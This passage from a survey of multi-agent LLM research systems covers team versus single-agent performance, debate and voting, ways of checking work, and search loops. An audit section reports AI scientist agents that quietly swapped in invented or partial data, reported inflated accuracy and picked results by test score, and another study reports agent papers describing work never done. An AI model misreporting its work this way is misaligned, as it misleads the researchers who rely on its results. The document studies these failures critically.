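Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. There is then less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination remains. On the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

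That caution is justified, because the 45% figure is the ratio of two estimated effects, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The falling returns are also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The term that remains significant is the single agent's success rate, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

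There are exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet adding an orchestrator made the results worse. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter at least as much as how often a single agent succeeds.

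### How errors spread

Without a step for comparing answers, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final result. Kim and colleagues used the records of the runs to estimate how much extra work errors caused. Errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as they did for a single agent, compared with 7.8 times in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. When they counted failed tasks instead, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

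The larger factor is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to coordination failures between agents, but independent agents do not coordinate, and they had no such failures in the paper's own classification. In the statistical analysis, this factor alone had no significant effect on success once the other measures were included.

Agents in independent teams overlooked already established information at a rate of 24.1%, close to the highest rate for single agents. The rate was 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, where the orchestrator could notice the omission while combining the results. Contradictions were also most common in independent teams and least common in centralised ones. Hybrid teams had more channels for catching errors, but these also gave the agents more ways to misunderstand one another. Their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages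 or two agents claiming the same task, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

However, the independent design is a weak version of working separately, because the program only joined the agents' answers together. A vote or a reliable checker could have rejected some of the wrong ones.

### The cost of coordination

Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns per task and centralised teams 28, while a single agent averaged 7. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for ten agents. But the curve is based on averages for teams of at most four, so it is weak evidence about teams of a hundred or a thousand. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five under an orchestrator.

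Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web development tasks, keeping the model and the roles the same. Larger teams always used more tokens in total. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at about eight agents on most tasks, and then rose. That minimum doesn't show that eight is the best team size, since tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do. The measure also leaves out whether the finished application works.

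Sometimes a team uses more tokens and time than a single agent without doing better. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test of decisions for a simulated Mars rover. With GPT-5.5, a team of specialists and an orchestrator used 3,160 tokens per decision and took 36 seconds, while a single agent used 548 tokens and took 6 seconds. The team did no better overall. It was slower partly because its orchestrator had to wait for the specialists.

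Agents may also cooperate badly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of agents were told to maximise their joint revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the more capable models withheld information anyway. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit communication rules helped those that tried to cooperate but lacked the skill. In coding, two models working together did worse than one alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026).

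### An argument from information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Since the agents write M using only C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer:

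I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader of C could write the messages itself and then answer as the team would, so it can never do worse than the team.

The argument assumes an ideal reader, which real models are not. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones, then gave the same damaged text to a single agent and to a team that worked through it in steps. The single agent did better with 30% of the text replaced, but the team was clearly ahead with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead. The argument also assumes that one agent could have all of C, so it doesn't cover a team that reads more than would fit in one context window, or one that gathers new evidence along the way.

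In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs, using four models and limits of 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. The agents had no tools and answered questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of a university there. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the best team scored 42.3% and the single agent 42.6%. Teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

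The single agent usually used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The limit also excluded the tokens that agents used to read one another's messages, which favored the teams. The budget was less exact for the two Gemini models, because Google's software did not reliably match the amount of reasoning to the requested budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a team of two debaters often scored highest on the harder set of questions, but its lead over the single agent was within the margin of error.

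### Creativity

Variety is useful in itself when the task is to produce ideas rather than answer questions. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, a Microsoft-affiliated study by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, compared 4,541 ideas from teams of agents with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks. The agents' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen idea from the agents would outscore one from the human teams about 86% of the time. The agents' ideas were more novel, but about as useful as the human teams' ideas.

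These ratings measure how novel and useful an idea seems as a proposal, not whether it would work or whether somebody has already published it. A high average score also does not mean that thousands of ideas differ from one another. Most of the research ideas in the study that Asaria and colleagues cite were duplicates, and a rater who sees one idea at a time cannot notice duplicates.

The teams of agents also outscored single agents. A discussion normally uses more tokens than one agent's answer, so this result shows that discussion helps only if the single agent could use as many tokens, for instance by drafting many ideas and choosing among them. Hu and colleagues do offer some evidence that the course of the discussion matters. Both agents and people had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely instead of staying on one theme. Agents also did better when they covered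 a wide range of topics in few steps, while people did better when each remark followed smoothly from the last.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Most of these tasks are much shorter than a research project. An expert needs 15 to 30 minutes for one of the financial questions, and the Minecraft tasks take a few moves. A single agent rarely fills its context window on tasks this short, so the tests largely leave out the main reason for using a team. Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged text suggests that teams could gain an advantage once a long project fills the window, although irrelevant sentences alone did not give them one.

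A longer project also has more hand-overs where a caveat can get lost, and more steps that depend on earlier ones. An experiment that needs the previous day's result is more like the Minecraft tasks, while reading forty papers is more like the financial ones. A long project usually includes both kinds of work, so a team could help with one part and hinder another.

The 45% rule offers little guidance here. A single agent has almost no chance of solving most open research problems, so they fall far below the threshold, in the range where a team might help. But the command-line results show that a low success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Open-ended work may also have no success rate to measure.

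The models in the main experiments are also about a year old or older. Kim and colleagues later repeated the web navigation test with three newer ones. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These results fit the idea that teams help most where a single agent is weak, but they do not show that newer models in general no longer benefit from teams. For each of the three, the statistical model that Kim and colleagues had fitted to the older models wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best.

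In contrast, sub-agents barely improved on a single agent in Lyu and colleagues' programming test with GPT-6.1 Sol. Later chapters describe two of the comparisons that come closer to research. One compares Station, whose agents choose their own questions, with its baselines, and the other compares thousands of agents with a single agent on gene data. For projects that last days, the single agent should be allowed to start new sessions and keep its files, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, a team may win only because its members start with empty contexts.

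## How agents check one another's work

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if a check can separate good results from bad ones. Teams of agents use five main kinds of check, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A critic reads the text | Contradictions, gaps in the argument, overstated conclusions | False numbers that fit together |
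| Several agents vote or debate | Mistakes that only a few of them make | Mistakes that most of them share |
| A reviewer reruns the code | Numbers that the code does not produce | Faults that give the same wrong number every time |
| A test suite | Results that break a test | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| A proof assistant | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

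The stronger checks apply to less research. A critic can read any draft, but a proof assistant cannot check a claim about yeast.

### A critic that reads the text

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how well an AI critic can detect faults from a paper alone. They had a Gemini 2.5 Flash model check projects from two paper-writing systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy test data, letting test data leak into training, misusing a performance measure, and reporting only the best of several results. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults were rare, so they inserted those by hand.

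With only the paper, the critic was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the code and run logs, it was right 74% of the time, finding 78% of the faults but wrongly flagging 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A newer model would probably do better with the code and logs, but no critic can detect a fault from the paper alone if the paper leaves out the evidence of it.

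Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports a similar finding from a study of 936 research agents. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text.

### Debate or a simple vote

In a vote, agents answer separately and the most common answer wins. In a debate, they read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and usually vote at the end. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared votes taken before and after the discussion to find out what it adds. Five agents answered seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

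With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting's lead over debate with Qwen came largely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. Debate therefore did not clearly make answers worse in general, but it offered little benefit over voting, which takes much less computation.

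Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then adds one to the weight of each answer it hears. Suppose the weights are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so the agent is right 60% of the time. If it hears five answers from agents with the same weights, three will be right on average. The weights then become 9 and 6, and the agent's chance of being right is 9/15, which is still 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower that chance, but the average stays the same. A majority vote among five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, is right 68% of the time.

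The model is based only on how many agents give each answer, so it leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that a good argument might beat a popular answer. Still, the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, as the model predicts. When the researchers used the answer key to make agents keep any correct answer they had reached, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%. Discussion may therefore be useful when a reliable check can keep agents from abandoning correct answers.

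Voting doesn't always beat debate. When the agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared ways of settling a debate and found that voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one risk of consensus, a case where criticism from other agents silenced a minority that was right. Choi and colleagues used small models and mostly short questions, so their result may not apply to a long argument about an experiment, where an agent can bring new evidence.

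### Shared blind spots

Agents built on the same model share its learned parameters and differ only in their instructions, their context and the random choice of tokens. A fresh context, like that of Aletheia's verifier, can help when an agent's earlier reasoning has led it into a mistake. It helps much less when the model has learned something false or tends to overlook a certain kind of error. Every copy then tends to make the same mistake, so extra reviewers add little, as the formula for correlated judgements in the previous chapter implies.

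Different models share mistakes too, probably in part because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of them, all 37 chose the same one of the nine wrong options.

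Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee a better vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, partly by luck because they were multiple-choice. Voting could not identify which model was right.

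A different model is probably more useful as a reviewer than as a voter, because one well-founded objection is enough to prompt a closer look. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a reviewer running on another model can find errors that a same-model reviewer misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. The point about ability fits Cognition's experience mixing models, where a weak model asked for help at the wrong times. The research also gives some support to Fujimura's choice of a reviewer from another company.

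### Rerunning the code: the audit of two AI scientists

To audit Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, Luo and colleagues invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. The systems had to write a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something was wrong.

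Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 were each run 20 times, and neither trained on the test data. But Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with invented data in one run and used only part of the supplied data in another, and it did not disclose this in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 made similar substitutions in five runs and did not disclose them in some of its papers. In four of those five runs, the reported accuracy was between 97% and 100%.

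High scores alone would not have exposed all seven cases, and finding two of them required inspecting the code. Agent Laboratory's run with invented data scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling. One run of The AI Scientist v2 scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, a difference that chance could explain.

A reviewer who reads only an agent's paper can miss a serious error. In a hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to test its method on a file of 10,000 examples, 30% of which have flipped labels. To save time, the agent writes a script that generates 1,000 clean examples instead, and the method classifies 975 of them correctly. The paper reports 97.5% accuracy, against a previous best of 70%. A critic reading the text finds the same figure in the abstract, the table and the conclusion, and has no grounds for rejecting it.

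Running the script again unchanged would also give 97.5%, because the script would make clean examples again. The reviewer has to rerun the code on the supplied file. If the method is as good there, it matches a correct label 97.5% of the time and a flipped label only when it makes a mistake, 2.5% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.975 × 0.7 + 0.025 × 0.3 = 0.69

At 69%, the method is slightly worse than the previous best. The example resembles a real run in which The AI Scientist v2 reported 97.48% where the ceiling was 70%.

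### Selective reporting and the developers' replies

Both systems have a component that scores finished experiments and chooses which to develop or report. In machine learning, that choice should depend on the training and validation data, and the test data should be kept for a final measurement. Otherwise the winner may have been lucky on the test. If the test scores of five equally good methods have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about one point, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

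Luo and colleagues gave each component five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and chose the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory's choice of the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and its choice of the one with the worst rose from 1% to 10%.

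These figures show that the systems strongly tended to select by test score. Because the researchers had rearranged the scores, the figures don't measure how often the systems' ordinary papers leave out worse results. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering performance measures, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

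Shah later presented the audit at a research integrity conference in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, he said that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint makes the narrower claim that the agents computed real scores on invented or incomplete data. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping.

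Samuel Schmidgall, a co-developer of Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously", and added that such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the outputs as they are. Both replies leave the checking to the user, who may not know that the data changed unless the system records it. Luo and colleagues want journals to require the logs and code with any paper by such a system.

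The two systems ran on models that are now old, but newer ones still make many reporting errors. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine single agents 15 research problems each. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The check was strict, since a paper failed if it failed any one item. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, and those by agents running on the same model did best, with 11 of 15 passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from another company, twice as many passed but the agents' makers ranked in the same order, so the ranking looks more reliable than the failure rate.

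Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced numbers from these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number alone would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, and people agreed with 78 of them. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also sound, so the lack of certification is not evidence that a number is false.

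### Test suites and the study of failed teams

Rerunning code shows what a program does. Agents can check whether that behavior is correct by running a test suite, a set of checks with known correct outcomes, but only for the cases the tests cover. An agent that writes the tests for its own program may build the same misunderstanding into both.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a chess program written by agents in ChatDev, the simulated software company. The program compiled and passed the agents' review, but they had not tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. The study covers 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems, mostly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period. Between 41% and 87% of tasks failed, depending on the system.

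Six experts first read about 150 of the records and derived 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels in a trial, but missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked. The 14 types fall into three categories:

| Category | Share of recorded failures | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements |
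| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting on a wrong assumption, withholding information |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), wrong checks (9.1%) |

The 24% probably understates the importance of checking, because a good final check could also catch many mistakes from the other two categories. Many of the verifiers checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled, even when told to be thorough. Adding a step that compared the program with the overall goal improved ChatDev's task success by 15.6%.

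Later work partly supports Cemri and colleagues' expectation that better models alone would not solve these problems. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, that different models fail in characteristic ways, and that AI judges disagree about the causes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes one case in which the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Lee and colleagues report that even the agents of 2026, which could review their own work up to five times, checked it leniently. These studies use different tasks and categories, so they cannot show whether the share of failures due to poor verification has changed since 2025.

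Other researchers have tried to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes methods that replay a run with one step changed, or insert a known fault and train a model to trace it. These methods can help developers repair a team, but someone first has to notice that the result is wrong.

### Proof assistants

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a test suite covers only a finite number. A proof assistant such as Lean rejects invalid steps that might persuade a panel of reviewers, regardless of how many agents worked on the proof or how confident they were.

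The weak point of checking work in Lean is the translation into formal language. Suppose a team has to find three positive whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³, which is impossible. If an agent translates "positive whole numbers" as Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a valid solution. Lean would accept it because Lean checks the solution only against the translated problem. Many of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems failed in a similar way, although Lean was not involved. They were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had evidently meant.

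Even when Lean has checked every step of the large proofs discussed in a later chapter, a person or an agent that understands the original problem still has to read the definitions and the final statement. This is far less work than reading the whole proof. However, an agent running on the same model as the one that translated the problem into Lean may well misread it in the same way.

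## Searching for better solutions when a program can score them

When a program can score results, agents can use the scores to guide a search as well as to check finished work. They try many candidates, keep the ones that score well and build on them.

### The propose-and-score loop

The search is a loop with five steps:

1. A language model reads the problem and some earlier candidates with their scores, and writes a new candidate, usually a program.
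2. A computer runs the candidate.
3. A scoring program checks that the output is valid and gives it a number.
4. The system stores the candidate if it scores well enough.
5. The system picks stored candidates for the model to vary, and returns to step 1 until the budget runs out.

People supply the problem, the scoring program and the budget, and often a simple program to start from.

Much of the later work is modeled on AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a programmer writes task-specific instructions, an example program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to the code, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. Because a search that kept only the best program could get stuck on small variants of it, AlphaEvolve also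 keeps good programs of different kinds, such as the best one of each length, and develops several populations separately.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier system that searched for single short functions. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), AlphaEvolve works on whole files and needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions, although testing one candidate can take about 100 hours of computing. It is hardly a team in the sense used here, because its models share only the stored programs.

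Writing a good scoring program can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The evolutionary part of the loop may matter less than it seems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that drawing 1,000 independent candidates from a language model with an improved prompt produced the same arrangement of circles as ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from the company Sakana AI. Without expert advice in its prompt, ShinkaEvolve found that arrangement in only one of three runs. The people who write the prompts probably deserve some of the credit for such results.

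### A record for 27 circles

A circle packing is a good example of a small result that anyone can check. The task is to place a given number of non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One circle scores 0.5, and two equal circles in opposite corners score 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

David Cantrell had held the record for 27 circles since about 2011, with a sum of radii of 2.685350. In August 2026 an AI agent at the technology company Cognizant reached 2.685979, an improvement of 0.023%. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, a reference table for such records, lists the new arrangement with downloadable coordinates and credits it to Cognizant's Jason Liang.

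Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes how Liang's group gave a coding agent built on Claude a benchmark and told it to write and rewrite its own solver. The agent's solver searches only over the positions of the centres. For any given centres, finding the best radii is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₇, subject to r_i + r_j ≤ d_ij and r_i ≤ b_i

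Here d_ij is the distance between centres i and j, and b_i is the distance from centre i to the nearest side of the square. A final step rescales the answer so that no circles overlap even slightly.

The record's age is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Packomania's table for this problem was offline from 2012 until 23 July 2026, eleven days before the new entry. Many other records were also broken in the same weeks. On 1 August alone, the site announced that Everett Dutton of Gurobi, which makes optimisation software, had improved the records for 26 different numbers of circles. Packomania credits the record for 32 circles to a work called *Not every discovery needs an LLM*.

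Finding the record also didn't require a team. Cognizant ran six improvement loops side by side, and one of them found the arrangement. Its first solver, which cost about $2.48 to produce, already reached the record in 10% of attempts. Another $12 or so of self-improvement raised this to 14%. Cognizant concludes that the loop made the solver more reliable, but it ran each version only 50 times, so the rise is from 5 successes to 7 and could easily be chance. Running the first solver 22 times would give about a 90% chance of finding the record (1 − 0.9²²).

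### AutoScientists: a team against one agent

Cognizant's solver could test an arrangement with little compute. In machine learning, each candidate may need a long training run, so choosing what to try matters more. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested whether a team of agents makes this choice better than a single agent.

The team normally has three analysts that propose experiments and six agents that run them. It has no orchestrator. The agents first discuss the problem on a shared forum and form smaller teams around different ideas, and the last agent to post records who is in each team. All of them can read the best program so far, a log of every experiment and a list of dead ends. They criticise proposed experiments before running them. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, they repeat the run with a different random seed before accepting it. When a team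 stops making progress, for instance after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

Gao and colleagues compared this team with Autoresearch, in which one coding agent edits a program, runs it and keeps the changes that help. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same budget for experiments.

| Test | Autoresearch (one agent) | AutoScientists (team) |
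| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 biomedical tasks: average percentile on public leaderboards | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Experiments needed to bring a small language model to the same quality | 65 | 34 |
| Accepted improvements to an already well-tuned training program | 0 in 100 experiments | 7 in 93 experiments |
| Prediction of how mutations affect the binding of a coronavirus protein (rank correlation, three runs) | 0.809 | 0.838 |

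The protein result is probably the most convincing, because the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs. On the biomedical tasks, more than four-fifths of the gain came from the nine drug discovery tasks, and the two systems scored the same on the six biomedical protein tasks. One of the seven accepted improvements only recalibrated the starting program's score, but another changed the order of two operations in the model, which the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts.

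In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of teamwork by having the agents work on four of the tasks without seeing one another's results. The full team did better on all four, but by very different amounts. On a task about communication between cells, the isolated agents scored 0.435 and the full team scored 0.924. On predicting whether a drug blocks an ion channel in the heart, the isolated agents scored 0.853 and the full team 0.867. A team that shared its results but had no analysts scored 0.738 on the drug task, lower than the isolated agents.

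The team and the single agent were allowed the same number of experiments, but the team used more tokens. The results therefore support using a team when experiments are the scarce resource, as they often are in research. They do not show that the team would still win if the single agent could spend as much money.

### EinsteinArena: agents with many owners

Unlike AutoScientists, whose agents all belong to one system, EinsteinArena is a public website where anyone's agents can work on the same open mathematical problems (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*). Each problem has a scoring program that agents can download, a leaderboard of the best solutions, and a forum. The site opened in March 2026 with problems taken from AlphaEvolve. By May, agents on the site had improved the listed best result on 11 of 15 problems.

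The main example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In a plane, where the spheres are circles, it is 6. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact value, but any valid arrangement gives a lower bound. The best known bound was 582 for about 40 years, until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

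An arrangement is either valid or not, which gives a search nothing to climb. EinsteinArena therefore scores the total overlap. If x₁, …, x_n are the directions of the spheres as vectors of length 1, the score is

C = Σ_{i<j} max(0, 2 − ‖2x_i − 2x_j‖)

and a score of exactly zero means that no spheres overlap. For 594 spheres, several agents made small improvements to an arrangement with a score of 0.156. An agent called alpha_omega_agents then posted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others refined it. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise, which cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that nearly all the inner products between the vectors were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution.

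Other mathematicians have accepted the advance. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026), by researchers including members of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, cites a new record in dimension 11 from AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena. The bound is now 604, but the community of agents added only the first of the eleven extra spheres. Bianchi and colleagues say they then "had agents build on their result" to get from 594 to 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) blurs this difference by crediting the whole rise to the collective process. It also mentions that Station, a multi-agent system covered in a later chapter, afterwards reported exact arrangements of 604 spheres.

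Bianchi and colleagues did not compare the community with a single agent. The submission history shows that the winning agent used another agent's arrangement, but it does not show that the winner needed a community to find one. Human involvement is also hard to judge, because the site does not collect information about who owns an agent or what instructions the owner gave it. Some of the 11 records are also weaker evidence than others. The largest jump, from 0.921 to 0.995, is on a problem about prime numbers that Bianchi and colleagues chose partly because people already had much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's.

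### EurekAgent: rules instead of a workflow

AlphaEvolve prescribes how the search proceeds. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) argue in *EUREKAGENT* that coding agents are now good enough to decide this themselves, and that designers should instead work on the agents' environment (permissions, shared files, budgets and ways for people to step in).

EurekAgent still has an outer structure. One session prepares the software, another proposes up to three ideas, and up to three sessions develop these in parallel for about two hours. The cycle repeats several times. Within a session the agent works as it likes, but it cannot read or change the scoring program. It also cannot see what the parallel sessions are doing until the round is over. Xin and colleagues added this rule to stop all the sessions from converging on one idea too early. AutoScientists, by contrast, lets all its agents see everything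 at once.

The system ran Claude Code with GLM-5.1, an openly available model. On a GPU programming task, its best program took 2,005 microseconds. The best competition entry took 2,096 when Xin and colleagues re-timed it on their own machine. The system reached medal level in six of seven machine-learning competitions, one more than the best earlier systems. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, it scored 0.380870, compared with 0.380871 on EinsteinArena and 0.380868 for the SimpleTES system. Reaching a score at this level evidently does not require a large community of agents.

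EurekAgent's most prominent result shows how much depends on the scoring program. For 26 circles it reports a sum of 2.635999, while Packomania's record is 2.635983. But EurekAgent's scoring program allows circles to overlap, or to cross the edge of the square, by up to one millionth. Call this tolerance ε. If the best sum without any overlap is S, then n circles can score up to

S(1 + ε) + nε/2

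because each radius can grow by ε/2 and the square can in effect grow by ε. With S = 2.6359831, n = 26 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 2.6359987, which rounds to EurekAgent's figure. The agents could therefore have got their score from the arrangement already on Packomania by using up the tolerance. The comparison with the previous AI result, 2.635986, is fair because the same tolerance applied, but 2.635999 is not a record for circles that don't overlap.

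The three mathematics results each cost less than $17 on average. Xin and colleagues did not test how one session would do with the same budget, or remove parts of the environment to see which ones mattered. They point to a benchmark where Claude Code and Codex, working alone, beat all the specialised research systems. That supports their doubts about fixed workflows, but it gives little evidence about whether their own environment or its parallel sessions improved the results.

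### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Part of it fits the loop because public benchmarks measure many kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten of these behaviours in small language models. These included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief).

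Four agents first survey the literature. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, trains the model for about half an hour, and posts the score and the code on a shared forum. For each benchmark b, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

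closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method can't score well by neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top method scored better than the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had not seen.

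Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents learned from each result. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the test for general abilities and scored above zero, a problem a trial run might have revealed.

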